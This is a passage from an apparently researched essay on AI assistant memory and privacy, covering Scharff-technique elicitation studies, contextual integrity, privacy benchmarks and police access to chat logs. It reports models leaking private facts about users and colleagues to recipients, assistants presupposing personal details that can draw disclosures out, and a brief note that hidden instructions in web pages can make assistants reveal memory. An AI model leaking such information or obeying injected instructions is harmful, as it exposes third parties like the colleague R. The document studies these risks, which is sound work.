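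In later experiments, interviewers began with the recital, and researchers compared the technique with the Direct Approach, a mixture of open and specific questions that American intelligence interviewers typically start with. May, Granhag and Oleszkiewicz (2014), in *Eliciting Intelligence Using the Scharff-Technique*, tested two versions on 90 participants and found that the technique produced more new information than direct questioning. Oleszkiewicz, Granhag and Kleinman (2014), in *On Eliciting Intelligence from Human Sources*, tested 119 people and found that interviewers who made only correct claims learned more than both those who asked direct questions and those who mixed correct claims with incorrect ones.

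Most sources talk to a handler more than once. In *Gathering human intelligence via repeated interviewing* (2017), Oleszkiewicz, Granhag and Kleinman interviewed 66 students three times each, half with the Scharff technique and half with direct questions. The Scharff technique produced significantly more new information over the three interviews combined. In *Eliciting information from small cells of sources* (2016), Granhag, Oleszkiewicz and Kleinman had 180 people study the plot in groups of three, then interviewed them one by one. Here the two methods obtained equal amounts of information.

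Two training studies tested whether working professionals could use the technique, and their results differ. In *Eliciting information from human sources*, Oleszkiewicz, Granhag and Kleinman (2017) recruited 64 Norwegian police handlers experienced with informants and trained half of them in the technique. The other half used whatever methods they liked. Police trainees played the sources. The trained handlers seemed less eager for information but collected more of it.

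Researchers then repeated the exercise with 37 Norwegian military intelligence officers, each of whom questioned two students over an internet call. Officers who had taken a 150-minute training course obtained an average of 4.9 new facts from each student, and untrained officers obtained 4.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the trained officers needed only about 16 minutes per interview, compared with 20 for the untrained officers.

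The technique therefore often obtains more information than direct questions do, but not reliably. Luke (2020) pooled the experiments in *A meta-analytic review of experimental tests of the interrogation technique* and concluded that they support the technique overall, but called for measures closer to practical results. Granhag is an author of every comparison described so far, so independent replication would be valuable. The High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group, an American government interrogation unit, funded two of the three studies in Oleszkiewicz's doctoral thesis, though according to the science news service idw it had no part in designing or running them.

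### How much sources think they have revealed

The experiments also measure whether people know what they have given away. May explains that after the interview, sources mark on a list of facts those they think they revealed, and on a second copy those they think the interviewer knew beforehand. Researchers can then compare how much new information sources believe they gave with how much they actually gave. A source who reveals five new facts, but wrongly thinks the interviewer already knew three of them, will count only two as new. Such a source may underestimate what the interviewer learned even while remembering the conversation perfectly.

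In both 2014 experiments, with 90 and 119 participants, people interviewed with the Scharff technique underestimated how much new information they had revealed, while people asked direct questions overestimated it. The groups of three showed the same pattern, even though the two methods had obtained the same amount of information. Group members interviewed with the Scharff technique also overestimated how much the other two had told the interviewer.

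In other experiments the effect was weaker. Over three interviews, sources again underestimated how much they had revealed, but not by a statistically significant amount. In the first test, people asked only open questions had as low an impression of what they had revealed as people questioned with the full technique, so a relaxed style of questioning may account for some of the effect. In the study of military officers, sources who spoke to trained officers were about right, estimating that they had given 5.4 new facts when they had given 4.9. Those who spoke to untrained officers felt more exposed than they were because of the direct questions, and thought they had given 7.3 new facts when they had given 4.2.

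The officers' interviews also suggest that recounting known facts at the start leads sources to underestimate what the officer has learned. The more facts an officer recounted, the more the source underestimated this, but sources did not reveal more. If the same is true of assistants, recalling old details would do more to reduce users' awareness of how much they are revealing than to increase how much they reveal.

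In *Eliciting intelligence from sources informed about counter-interrogation strategies*, Rantamäki, Antfolk and colleagues (2020) tested whether warning people helps them resist elicitation. They advised half of their 120 sources to consider carefully what the interviewer already knew and to reveal only that. The warned sources did this no better than the others, giving an average of 1.62 facts the interviewer already knew, compared with 1.65. Among sources who faced the Scharff technique, those who had been warned tried more defences, but the researchers concluded that the technique and direct questioning might be about equally robust against such defences.

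The warning in that experiment was brief, and the defence it taught was difficult because a source has to guess correctly what the interviewer knows. A plain rule, such as never discussing a colleague's health, would be easier to follow. But a general notice telling users to be careful about what they share would give them even less guidance than Rantamäki's sources had.

### What an assistant does in ordinary help

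Suppose R.'s colleague returns in the fifth month for help with another rota. The assistant replies pleasantly, recalls the late shifts and the Thursdays, and drafts a rota that avoids both. It adds that it has left room for R.'s appointments. The user has never mentioned any appointments, but thanks the assistant and says the appointments finish in June. This exchange is normal help, and it also closely resembles the insurance investigator's conversation.

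An assistant easily matches the first two tactics. It is usually polite and patient, and it seldom needs to press users, because they explain their circumstances to get a useful answer.

An assistant with memory can use the third tactic, appearing to know it all. *Using the Scharff-technique to elicit information* (May and Granhag, 2016) reports two experiments with 60 participants each. Participants memorised 14 pieces of information about a terrorist group and phoned an interviewer, who recounted general facts about seven of those topics before a staged call interrupted the conversation. In half of the conversations, the interviewer first claimed to have most of the important information already. In the others, the interviewer went straight to the facts. Participants who heard no such claim believed that the interviewer knew more, and they searched less actively for gaps in the interviewer's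 knowledge. An assistant that works a remembered detail into a draft without comment resembles the interviewer who went straight to the facts.

Scharff's prisoners, however, did not know where his facts came from, whereas the user supplied the facts about R. and may remember doing so. A user who remembers has less reason to think the assistant knows more. But after four months of chats, some users will have forgotten, and those who have connected a calendar or mailbox cannot easily tell what the assistant has found there. These users could reasonably assume that it already knows why R. is away.

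The fourth tactic, offering claims, is hard to avoid in careful work, because an assistant that restates its understanding of a task gives the user a chance to catch mistakes. But a restatement can include a guess. The user may confirm the guess or correct it with the truth, just as people correct a collector who says something false on purpose. An assistant that wrongly assumed R. was on a training course every second Thursday might learn the real reason faster than one that assumed nothing.

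A presupposition can also go unanswered. In the study of military officers, the researchers counted a claim as confirmed only if the source clearly said it was true; silence didn't count. An assistant's memory may be less strict. If the user ignores the remark about appointments and asks for the draft as a spreadsheet, the remark stays in the log, and a later summary could treat it as something the user accepted. The experiments provide little evidence about this risk, because a human interviewer who mistakes silence for agreement misleads only himself, while a mistaken note about R. could affect how the assistant describes R. for months.

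The fifth tactic is to ignore new information. Software that writes memories in the background does much the same thing, but without any pretence. The assistant thanks the user, corrects the rota and moves on, and the conversation may never show that June was the detail worth keeping.

### Willing users and assistants without a motive

The first weakness of the comparison is that the people in the experiments were mostly students playing a part and told to hold something back. Users come to an assistant for help and have good reason to explain themselves. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, describes the Scharff technique as a way to get more information from sources who are not completely cooperative. Oleszkiewicz's thesis, *Eliciting human intelligence* (2016), includes an experiment with 200 people in which sources varied in how willing and able they were to inform.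 The technique's advantage over direct questions was greatest with the less cooperative sources. A user who is happy to talk would probably answer a plain question just as fully, so the tactics might add very little.

Users are more open about some subjects than others, however. Someone may describe their own health freely but feel that a colleague's is not theirs to discuss. A user who needs a workable rota but would rather not explain R.'s absences is in nearly the same position as the sources in Granhag and colleagues' studies, who had a reason to say something and a reason not to say too much. The research applies best to such users. Others may feel no reluctance to talk about R., in which case no tactic is needed to draw them out.

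A more basic objection is that elicitation by definition has a purpose, which an assistant need not have. Scharff chose his remarks to get military secrets. An assistant that mentions R.'s appointments may only be producing a likely-sounding sentence about a rota. Its developer does benefit from details that make memory more useful. That is a motive for keeping what users say, but it doesn't show that anyone has built the assistant to steer them.

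The assistant's lack of a motive matters a great deal for blame, but less for what happens to R. Sources in the experiments could not see the interviewer's intentions and reacted only to what the interviewer said, so the same words might have the same effect on a user even if the assistant had no motive for saying them. But intention also determines what a speaker says. An interviewer who wants to know about R.'s health will make one claim after another about it, while an assistant with no such aim will mostly make claims about shifts and desks, and will draw out something sensitive only occasionally, by accident. Because so many people use assistants, there could still be many such accidents, but the experiments cannot show how many.

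Research older than today's assistants suggests that techniques based on politeness and rapport can work even when the other party is a machine. In *Intimate Exchanges* (2000), Youngme Moon of Harvard Business School had people answer personal questions on a computer. When the program introduced its questions with facts about itself, such as how fast it ran or that it sometimes crashed, people gave more intimate answers than those who received the questions alone. People also disclosed more when the questions progressed gradually from trivial matters to private ones. The FBI lists both among its elicitation techniques, describing the first as giving information in the hope of getting some back and the second as moving a conversation from the general to the specific.

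Moon's participants knew that the computer could not care about their answers, yet many responded as they might to a person who had confided in them. But they were talking about themselves, in reply to open requests, and the experiment did not test whether people tell a computer more about their colleagues or lose track of what they have said.

Most of the Scharff experiments took place by phone, and text may work differently. CREST notes that delayed replies and the absence of tone and gesture make it harder to build rapport in online chat, and that researchers have had to adapt interviewing methods for it. An assistant replies quickly, but its text still lacks tone and gesture. Experiments on assistants themselves are needed to test whether memory leads users to say more.

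If the interviewing research does carry over, a designer who tried to make an assistant more discreet by banning only personal questions would remove the more transparent way of drawing people out and leave remarks that presuppose personal facts. A user who reads "Why is R. away on Thursdays?" can see what the assistant is asking for and can decline to say, while a remark about R.'s appointments gives no such warning. In the experiments, direct questions also generally left people overestimating what they had revealed, which gives them a reason to be careful.

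An assistant that avoided both would still have received the original four remarks about R, because the user volunteered them. An assistant that asked no questions could have stored all four.

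## The case for judging where information goes, not how much is kept

An assistant could store the four remarks about R. for months without doing R. any harm. R. is harmed when one of them, or a conclusion drawn from them, reaches someone who should not have it. On this view, privacy depends much more on where information goes, and on what terms, than on how much is stored.

The best-known form of this view is contextual integrity, the theory that a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which someone shared the information. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Helen Nissenbaum (2004) drew on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that different spheres of life have different rules of justice. She used the theory to explain how surveillance can violate privacy even in public places.

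### The five parts of a flow

In Nissenbaum's account, social life consists of distinct settings, such as healthcare, education and work. Each has its own roles and purposes, and its own norms about information, many of them unwritten. Tenants expect to give a building's owner details of their finances. A friend who reveals the details of someone's troubled marriage has broken a norm, even if nobody ever asked for secrecy. To compare a flow with the norms, Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, specifies five things:

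1. the sender;
2. the recipient;
3. the subject, meaning the person the information is about;
4. the type of information;
5. the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information passes, such as in confidence or for one purpose only.

A change in any of the five parameters can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. Nissenbaum argues that street cameras change the transmission principle, because people can see which passers-by are looking at them but not who is watching through a camera. This is a reply to defenders of the cameras, who often point out that any passer-by could see the same people.

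R.'s colleague may properly ask an assistant for help with a shift rota. Suppose the colleague later asks it to draft a message to their manager about next month's cover, and the draft mentions that R. seems to be having medical treatment. The information is still about R., but almost everything else about the exchange has changed, including who receives it.

| | Asking for help with the rota | Sending the draft to the manager |
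|---|---|---|
| Sender | R.'s colleague | R.'s colleague, using the assistant's words |
| Recipient | The assistant and the company that runs it | The manager |
| Subject | R. | R. |
| Type of information | When R. can work | A guess about R.'s health |
| Transmission principle | For planning shifts | None that R. or the colleague chose |

Memory makes this kind of change more likely. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell assistants. They concluded that memory alters the transmission principle, because what a user says for one task becomes available for every later one. Interviewees also judged the same disclosure differently depending on whether they saw the recipient as a patient assistant or as a company holding their data. They were talking about their own disabilities,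 but R.'s colleague could just as easily overlook the company behind the assistant.

### Why a large store can be harmless

Nissenbaum writes that her theory "does not valorize information containment", and she rejects definitions that equate privacy with secrecy or data minimisation. A family doctor may hold thirty years of records on a patient without ever wronging them, while a receptionist who posts one test result to the wrong address does real damage. An assistant could likewise hold 300 notes about R.'s shifts and use them only for rotas. Deleting 299 of them would not protect R. if the remaining note ended up in the message to the manager.

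Nissenbaum also thinks equating privacy with secrecy weakens the case for privacy. Convenience, security and medical care all require information to flow, so anyone who defines privacy as stopping that flow will keep having to give up privacy to get them. If privacy means appropriate flow, a patient loses none when their doctor reads their file.

The theory also offers another way to understand Charles Medico's rap sheet. Nissenbaum discusses court records that were once kept on paper in courthouses and are now online. Comparing the five parts shows that the move changed who can receive the records and on what terms, a change that people who say "public is public" overlook. A judge who reasoned this way about Medico would avoid Kerr's difficulty of deciding how many records make a mosaic, but would have to decide which norms apply, which can be just as contentious.

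The theory is harder to apply to inferred facts. Nissenbaum describes a chain in which analysts derive more revealing data from simpler data, and asks whether the norms for the simpler data are enough to govern the result. In R.'s case they are not, because a norm that lets colleagues discuss shifts does not extend to conclusions about health, which are a different type of information. But somebody has to notice that the type has changed, and an assistant can write "R.'s appointments" into a draft when nobody has.

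### How well models keep memory in its place

Researchers have built benchmarks, or standard tests, to measure whether models respect such norms. One is *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. It uses ten people invented by a language model, each with about 147 facts in memory on subjects such as health, money and relationships. Each person has about 46 tasks that involve writing to a particular recipient, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease.

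Another model, GPT-5, labelled the facts as necessary or inappropriate for each task. It did this in three roles: someone very protective of privacy, someone pragmatic and someone unconcerned. The researchers used a label only if all three roles agreed, which limits the test to fairly clear cases. The average task had about 7 facts to share and 84 to withhold.

The model under test receives all the memories along with the task and writes the message five times. Its completeness score is the average share of necessary facts it includes. Its violation score is the share of facts it reveals at least once, in any attempt at any task where it should have withheld them. This is a worst-case measure, so a score of 25 percent does not mean that a quarter of messages leak. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing a certain fact each time it writes a message, the chance that it reveals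 the fact at least once in 200 messages is 1 − 0.999<sup>200</sup>, or about 18 percent.

Violations ranged from 14.8 percent for GPT-4o to 69.1 percent for Qwen-3 32B, with GPT-5 at 25.1 percent. GPT-4o did best partly because it shared less of everything, and it included only 44 percent of the necessary facts. In one lease negotiation, the message to the landlord mentioned that the user's nursing licence had been suspended. More often, models chose the right subject but the wrong details. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 81.7 percent of the financial facts it needed and 14.3 percent of the financial facts it should not have had.

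One experiment supports the concern about accumulation. Mireshghallah and colleagues kept the number of necessary facts in GPT-5's memory constant and gradually added inappropriate ones. Privacy violations rose steadily, while completeness stayed the same. The extra facts only gave the model more to reveal. Storing more information can therefore cause privacy violations, even if the amount stored is the wrong way to define them.

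Stricter privacy instructions reduced GPT-5's violations but also made it leave out more of what the recipient needed. Letting a Qwen model reason before answering reduced violations with almost no loss of usefulness. Later training can undo such gains. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that harmless-looking fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) can make models worse at telling necessary memories from inappropriate ones.

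*CIMemories* tests models from 2025 or earlier, and its facts are all about the user. Some of the invented life events, such as a spouse's infidelity, also involve someone else. But GPT-5 was instructed to pick out what the user would not want to share, so the spouse's wishes did not affect the labels.

### What a recipient can work out

*CIMemories* counts a fact as revealed only if the message states it in full, so a message that hints at an illness without naming it would not count as revealing it. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, released October 2026) measured these hints by having a second model read each reply and guess private information about the sender.

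Their benchmark combines ten invented users, ten sensitive attributes (such as diabetes, pregnancy, religion or low income) and ten routine requests about hotels, travel, meals and meetings. Leaving out implausible combinations gives 950 cases. Each user's memory contains 27 ordinary statements and three that point to the sensitive attribute. The researchers scored only tasks that a model could complete without using the sensitive information. They also subtracted the guesser's success rate when the three statements were missing, to correct for lucky guesses.

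The table shows how often at least one of five replies named the attribute, and how often the guesser identified it within three guesses. The privacy prompt told models not to overshare and to include only personal details the recipient needed.

| Model | Named, ordinary prompt | Guessed, ordinary prompt | Named, privacy prompt | Guessed, privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 40.8% | 0.0% | 25.2% |
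| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 26.1% | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 19.4% | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 55.7% | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 61.3% | 14.7% | 37.4% |

With the privacy prompt, three of the models almost never named the attribute, but the prompt reduced hints much less. It lowered usefulness only slightly. GPT-6.1 Sol met all of a task's real requirements 94.8 percent of the time with the prompt and 95.1 percent without it. Setting GPT-6.1 Sol to reason for longer did not reliably reduce the hints.

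Removing the name of the condition from memory did not help much either. One edited tax record no longer mentioned type 1 diabetes but still listed insulin and glucose monitoring. With the privacy prompt, the guesser's first guess was right 20.6 percent of the time with the edited records and 21.0 percent with the originals. A filter that removes a diagnosis may therefore leave the evidence for it.

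Many of the hints came from favours the task did not require. An assistant booking a hotel for a user with diabetes might request a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies. Huang and colleagues suggest asking whether the room has a refrigerator without mentioning medication. An assistant helping to plan a team outing could be just as considerate to R. by asking the manager for a venue with a lift, an early finish and any day but the alternate Thursdays. It would then have told the manager most of what made the remarks by R.'s colleague revealing.

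*InferPriv* tests only facts about the user, and its guesser has no information about the sender beyond the message. A manager who already knows R. might guess more. Users can also spot their own secrets in a draft more easily than they can see what it implies about a colleague.

### When colleagues share an assistant

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to R.'s situation. The benchmark's 265 workplace scenarios involve information about other people, both colleagues and outsiders such as hospital patients. In one example, the person scheduling a meeting needs to know that an employee is unavailable from 10 to 11, but not that the employee has a medical appointment.

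Every fact has one label for whether the task needs it and another for which users may see it. The human resources department, for instance, might be entitled to know about an appointment but should still not use it to assign work. The researchers gave eight models a strong privacy instruction and compared several ways of organising the system.

When a single agent held everyone's information, models passed on an average of 36.8 percent of the inappropriate facts in at least one of three runs. The figure fell to 19.0 percent when each user had a separate agent and the agents messaged one another directly. But separate agents also collected fewer of the necessary facts. GPT-5.6 Sol collected 97.0 percent of them as a single agent and only 53.9 percent when it had to ask other agents. In the designs with separate agents, at least 79.6 percent of each model's runs either leaked an inappropriate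 fact or missed a necessary one.

As a single agent, GPT-5.6 Sol passed on 0.2 percent of facts unrelated to the task, 35.7 percent of private details attached to something useful, and 42.9 percent of facts that looked relevant but should not have affected the decision. An assistant planning a rota would therefore be unlikely to mention R.'s divorce, but might well explain why R. is away on Thursdays.

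Gupta and colleagues then gave the separate agents both private memories and a shared one. The agents completed more of their work and sent fewer messages, so they leaked less in conversation. But the share of restricted facts that reached the wrong user's agent or a memory it could read rose from 14.9–28.0 percent to 35.6–50.0 percent, depending on the privacy instruction. Writing a note into a memory that colleagues can read is a flow of information to them, so someone who judges privacy by flows can object to this kind of storage no matter how many notes are kept.

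*PiSAs* uses invented users who cooperate and tests each task in isolation, so its results do not show what happens when an assistant recalls a remark months later. People also disagree about the norms. In a check on three of the nine groups of scenarios, human experts agreed with the labels for who may see a fact in only 80.6 percent of cases.

### Checking each flow before replying

Models often recognise private information and reveal it anyway. *Privacy in Action* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that a model identified information as sensitive 98 percent of the time when asked, but leaked it in 33 percent of cases when carrying out a task. Its written reasoning was mostly about finishing the task and rarely mentioned privacy.

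Their fix, PrivacyChecker, instructs the model to consider privacy before it replies. The model lists each flow of information the task would involve, with its sender, recipient, subject, type and transmission principle. It decides whether each flow is appropriate and gives a short reason, then writes the reply, omitting or generalising any information it has ruled out. In R.'s case, the reply to the manager should include "R. is unavailable on the 14th" and leave out the guess about treatment.

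On 493 test cases, PrivacyChecker reduced GPT-4o's leak rate from 33.1 to 8.3 percent and DeepSeek-R1's from 36.1 to 7.3 percent. GPT-4o's helpfulness score fell from 2.69 to 2.45 out of 3. When one Qwen model had to make its judgments without writing them down, its leak rate rose from 15.9 to 30.6 percent.

Wang and colleagues found that in 18 of the 36 leaks that remained with DeepSeek-R1, the model had wrongly approved the flow. In another 11, it had correctly rejected the flow but leaked the information anyway. PrivacyChecker's leak rate was about 16 percent on 36 harder cases that involved three tools, such as email, a calendar and a notes app, compared with about 7 percent on tasks with two tools. The paper's examples include both personal information, such as a user's Social Security number, and business information, such as a company's confidential strategic plan.

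A later test was less encouraging. Gupta and colleagues report that PrivacyChecker reduced the violation rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a single agent, from 24.8 to about 6 percent. But the first figure covers all their scenarios, and the second covers a sample. In their results for a sample of 36 scenarios, the same model with the same privacy instruction had a violation rate of 6.5 percent without the checker. Most of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the choice of scenarios. Without a privacy instruction, the checker made a somewhat larger difference, reducing the rate from 20.0 to 16.1 percent.

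A list of flows may also miss hints. A request for a venue with a lift, for example, may suggest a health condition without looking like health information. Huang and colleagues propose using a separate model to look for such hints in a reply and rewrite it. They also suggest withholding sensitive memories from the assistant unless the task needs them.

### When the rules fail

People who object to accumulation can accept all of this and still point out that rules about flow protect R. only while everyone follows them. An assistant that checks its replies cannot stop a thief from copying the stored notes or a court from ordering the company to hand them over. The company could also use the notes for a new purpose, such as helping employers screen job applicants. In each case, the harm to R. depends on how much the company kept.

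Defenders of contextual integrity have a partial reply. Each of these events is a new flow, with a new recipient or new terms, and comparing the five parts is a good way to expose a new use that a company presents as business as usual. The original terms can also include a time limit. If R.'s colleague mentions the Thursdays to plan a rota, the company could have a duty to delete that information once the rota is finished, because the colleague shared it for that purpose.

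That reply explains why a breach is wrong but does nothing to prevent one. If a company cannot guarantee that the terms on which it received information will be honored, it is safest to keep less of it, as the accumulation view recommends. The *CIMemories* experiment with growing memories gives a reason to keep less even if no breach occurs.

Although R. could also object to having had no say in the norms, contextual integrity gives R. more protection than the usual system of notice and consent. Under that system, a company may do almost anything that it discloses and the user accepts, and R. never saw the notice. Workplace norms apply to R.'s colleague whether or not R. is present, and the colleague cannot waive them by changing a setting.

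But norms can shift, and companies can help shift them. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critique of the theory as a possible legal rule, warns that data practices that survive a court challenge can become part of the social background against which judges assess the next case. If enough people discuss their colleagues with assistants, the habit may come to seem acceptable even though no one asked the colleagues.

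Nissenbaum counts only legitimate norms and places great weight on the purpose of each setting. People at R.'s workplace need to know when R. can work but seldom need a diagnosis, even if sharing one becomes common. Someone still has to judge what is appropriate. GPT-5 did this from the user's side in *CIMemories*, while the researchers in *PiSAs* wrote the rules themselves, drawing on regulations and workplace procedures. To find out what people in R.'s position consider appropriate, researchers would have to ask them to label facts that others might mention about them.

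## The case for keeping memory and guarding access to it

The fourth view starts from cases like that of R.'s colleague, who had to fill a rota and could not have got a useful answer that left R. out. Someone caring for a father with dementia needs answers that take account of his medicines, his moods and a sister who won't help look after him, and will need them again next week. If the assistant deleted those details overnight, it would protect the father's privacy but make his care worse. On this view, providers should let users keep such details and should concentrate on controlling who else can access them.

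People have long kept details like these. A diary may describe illnesses and quarrels in half a dozen families, and a mailbox may hold twenty years of other people's confidences. People usually protect these records from outsiders, and nobody expects the owner to ask permission from everyone who appears in them. EFF, an American digital-rights group, argues that police should need a warrant to read a chat thread with an assistant, because a single thread can contain what people once locked away in a handwritten diary. The comparison fits a chat log better than an assistant's memory, though, because a diary contains only what its owner wrote, while the assistant's software composes its own notes about R. and may bring them up unasked.

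### What users would lose

Taheri and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled adults, seven of whom were glad that an assistant carried information about their disability or body from one chat to the next, because it spared them from explaining it again. One blind participant complained that a smart speaker "just cannot remember I'm blind" and was about to pay for ChatGPT to avoid having to keep reminding it. The researchers regard memory as an accessibility feature for people who type slowly, and they ask designers who would weaken it for privacy to consider which users that choice would burden.

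An assistant could remember that its user is blind without remembering anything about R. But details about a user can't always be separated from details about other people. One participant, who uses a power wheelchair, had told an assistant about the caregivers who prepare things each morning. After that, whenever the assistant suggested a glass of water before bed, it added that the caregivers should loosen the bottle cap, even if no caregiver was there. The reminder was a nuisance, but an accurate account of this participant's day has to include the caregivers.

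The study had only twelve participants, most of them experienced with technology, so it cannot show how common these experiences are. It also did not ask the caregivers what they thought. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), but they too did not ask the people whom users discuss. About 82 percent of respondents rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, yet 47 percent had discussed health with ChatGPT.

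The respondents also judged scenarios in which someone shared their chats. Asking for consent, making the chats anonymous and removing personal details made the sharing more acceptable. It made no detectable difference whether the chats went to a hospital or a technology company. These results support safeguards more than contextual integrity's emphasis on the recipient. But the consent in these scenarios came from the user, not from other people mentioned in the chats. The respondents were also unwilling to give a chatbot access to their email, even in return for a $200-a-month subscription, so the survey gives little support to assistants that read whole mailboxes.

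### Leaving control to the user

On this view, the first safeguard is the user's control over what an assistant keeps, and many people use such controls. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists about 1.6 million data access requests and 750,000 deletion requests from users worldwide in 2024. The company fulfilled nearly all of them at least in part.

The interviews suggest that fewer people would manage memory one detail at a time. One participant regularly asks each assistant what it knows, finds the answer about 90 percent right and corrects the rest. But when the interviewer proposed letting users choose whether the assistant remembers each message, four of the eight people who discussed the idea rejected it. One said it was impossible to define in advance when a detail would be relevant, and another never noticed ChatGPT saving anything. People who don't notice an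 assistant saving a note about their own health are unlikely to notice it saving one about R.

The participant with the forgetful smart speaker wanted to control only who could get into the account. If nobody else could, the participant thought, the assistant might as well remember everything. This is the purest version of the fourth view. However, the participant uses a sibling's paid account, so the condition may already be hard to meet.

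### Who can reach the store

Access controls can't protect R. from the colleague who supplied the remarks, because the account holder can always read the stored notes. So can people who share the account or know the phone's passcode. Access controls also don't prevent mistakes inside an account. One of Taheri and colleagues' participants does research for clients, and an assistant began to treat a client's details as the participant's own, listing organisations the participant had never worked for.

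The provider's staff may also see some conversations. OpenAI's software flags chats that show signs of danger for human reviewers, who report the user to the police if they find an imminent and credible risk to others. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) describes a Florida man who, according to police, repeatedly told ChatGPT that he planned to rape and murder his former girlfriend. OpenAI contacted the FBI, local police identified the woman from the information it forwarded, and the man later pleaded guilty to stalking and making threats. The company's ability to read his chats may have protected the woman he mentioned in them, and a rule that kept staff out of every log would have prevented the report. In Canada, OpenAI had banned the account of the alleged perpetrator of a mass killing but had not told the authorities, and its chief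 executive, Sam Altman, later apologised.

Some logs become public because a company fails to secure them. In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had left a database open to anyone on the internet. It contained more than a million log entries, including chat messages in plain text. Researchers have also shown that hostile instructions hidden in a web page or document can cause an assistant to reveal what is in its memory.

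In the other well-known case of 2025, private conversations became public through a ChatGPT sharing feature rather than a break-in. Users could create a link to a conversation and choose to make it discoverable by search engines. That summer, as Tran and colleagues mention, people learned that Google was indexing conversations that users had not meant to publish. OpenAI withdrew the option. A friend or colleague described in one of those chats had no part in the decision to share it, and better protection against intruders would not have helped them.

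In civil cases, each side can also demand relevant material from the other, often including the contents of phones and computers. A teenager known in court papers as R.K.C. sued several social media companies, saying their apps had harmed his mental health. The companies' lawyers put his ChatGPT conversations into the public record. In one, he had asked ChatGPT to explain his father's question about what would make him happy if a million-dollar settlement didn't. Anyone can now read what the father said to his son. One of the boy's lawyers said the chats did not affect the outcome of the case.

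OpenAI (2026) also accepts civil demands for user data and says it will notify users beforehand where it legally can. It may object if the user is the opposing party and the litigant has not first tried to get the data from them. Litigants therefore ordinarily get the data from the user's own devices, where the provider's security offers little protection. In exceptional cases, such as the copyright litigation against OpenAI, a court may order the company itself to preserve and hand over logs on a large scale.

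Waldvogel and De Vynck found chatbot logs in only 12 court cases over two years. The number of investigations and lawsuits that use them must be higher, because police and civil litigants do not have to present everything they obtain.

### How police obtain chat logs

The simplest way for police to see what is on a phone is to ask its owner. Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) told Waldvogel and De Vynck that most people agree. In September 2025, a student in Missouri suspected of damaging 17 cars let officers look through his phone. They found that he had asked ChatGPT on the night of the damage whether anyone could know it was him.

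When police go to the company instead, the main statute is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which limits what communications providers may give the government. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that the Act requires a warrant for both the user's prompts and the assistant's replies. A conversation with software can count as a communication, she reasons, because courts have treated the exchange between a browser and a website as an electronic communication for over 20 years, even though only a computer is at the other end.

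OpenAI's practice matches her reading. Its policy on government requests requires American authorities to get a warrant or its equivalent for the content of chats (OpenAI, 2026). A subpoena or court order can be enough for other account data, and the company may disclose data without either in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. Pfefferkorn finds xAI's policy more ambiguous because it refers to "a subpoena, court order, or warrant", but the FBI did use a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's assistant.

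The number of government requests OpenAI receives has grown quickly from a low base.

| Requests to OpenAI | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For content | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| For other account data | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 |

The first two columns come from OpenAI's half-yearly reports, and the third from its *Trust & transparency*. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data for 62 of the 75 content requests, covering 84 accounts. Anthropic received two content requests in the same period, covering eight accounts, and disclosed data for both. Pfefferkorn calls OpenAI's total "shockingly minuscule" for a company whose weekly users exceed a tenth of the world's population. An ordinary person's chats are therefore very unlikely to reach the police this way, though the trend is upward.

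Most known warrants name a suspect. In June 2026, a federal judge in Manhattan refused to cancel a warrant for the ChatGPT records of a man accused of securities fraud. He had argued that the search would expose his legal defence, and the judge left him free to claim privilege over particular items later.

A September 2025 warrant worked in the opposite direction, using known prompts to identify a user. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes a child exploitation case in which investigators knew the suspect only by an online username. He had told an undercover agent about two of his ChatGPT prompts, including one about what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek. Investigators used the prompts and ChatGPT's replies to specify the account, and ordered OpenAI to identify its owner.

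That warrant sought one person, but Pfefferkorn points out that a company able to find one account by its prompts could presumably list every account that contained a given phrase. If the phrase were R.'s name, the search would bring together remarks about R. from several colleagues, a cousin and a former landlord. OpenAI's policy says a request must unambiguously identify the accounts it concerns, which a request for this kind of search could not do. It is unknown whether the company would hold to that policy under pressure. After Google began complying with geofence warrants, they grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States.

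### What lawyers expect from *Chatrie*

Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, think the Supreme Court's ruling in *Chatrie* undercuts the government's main argument for reading chat logs without a warrant, which is that users give up their privacy by typing into a company's system. The ruling does not mention AI, and they warn lawyers not to rely on it alone because it concerned people's movements rather than their words. For words, they cite *United States v. Warshak* (2010), in which a federal appeals court held that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in emails stored with a provider.

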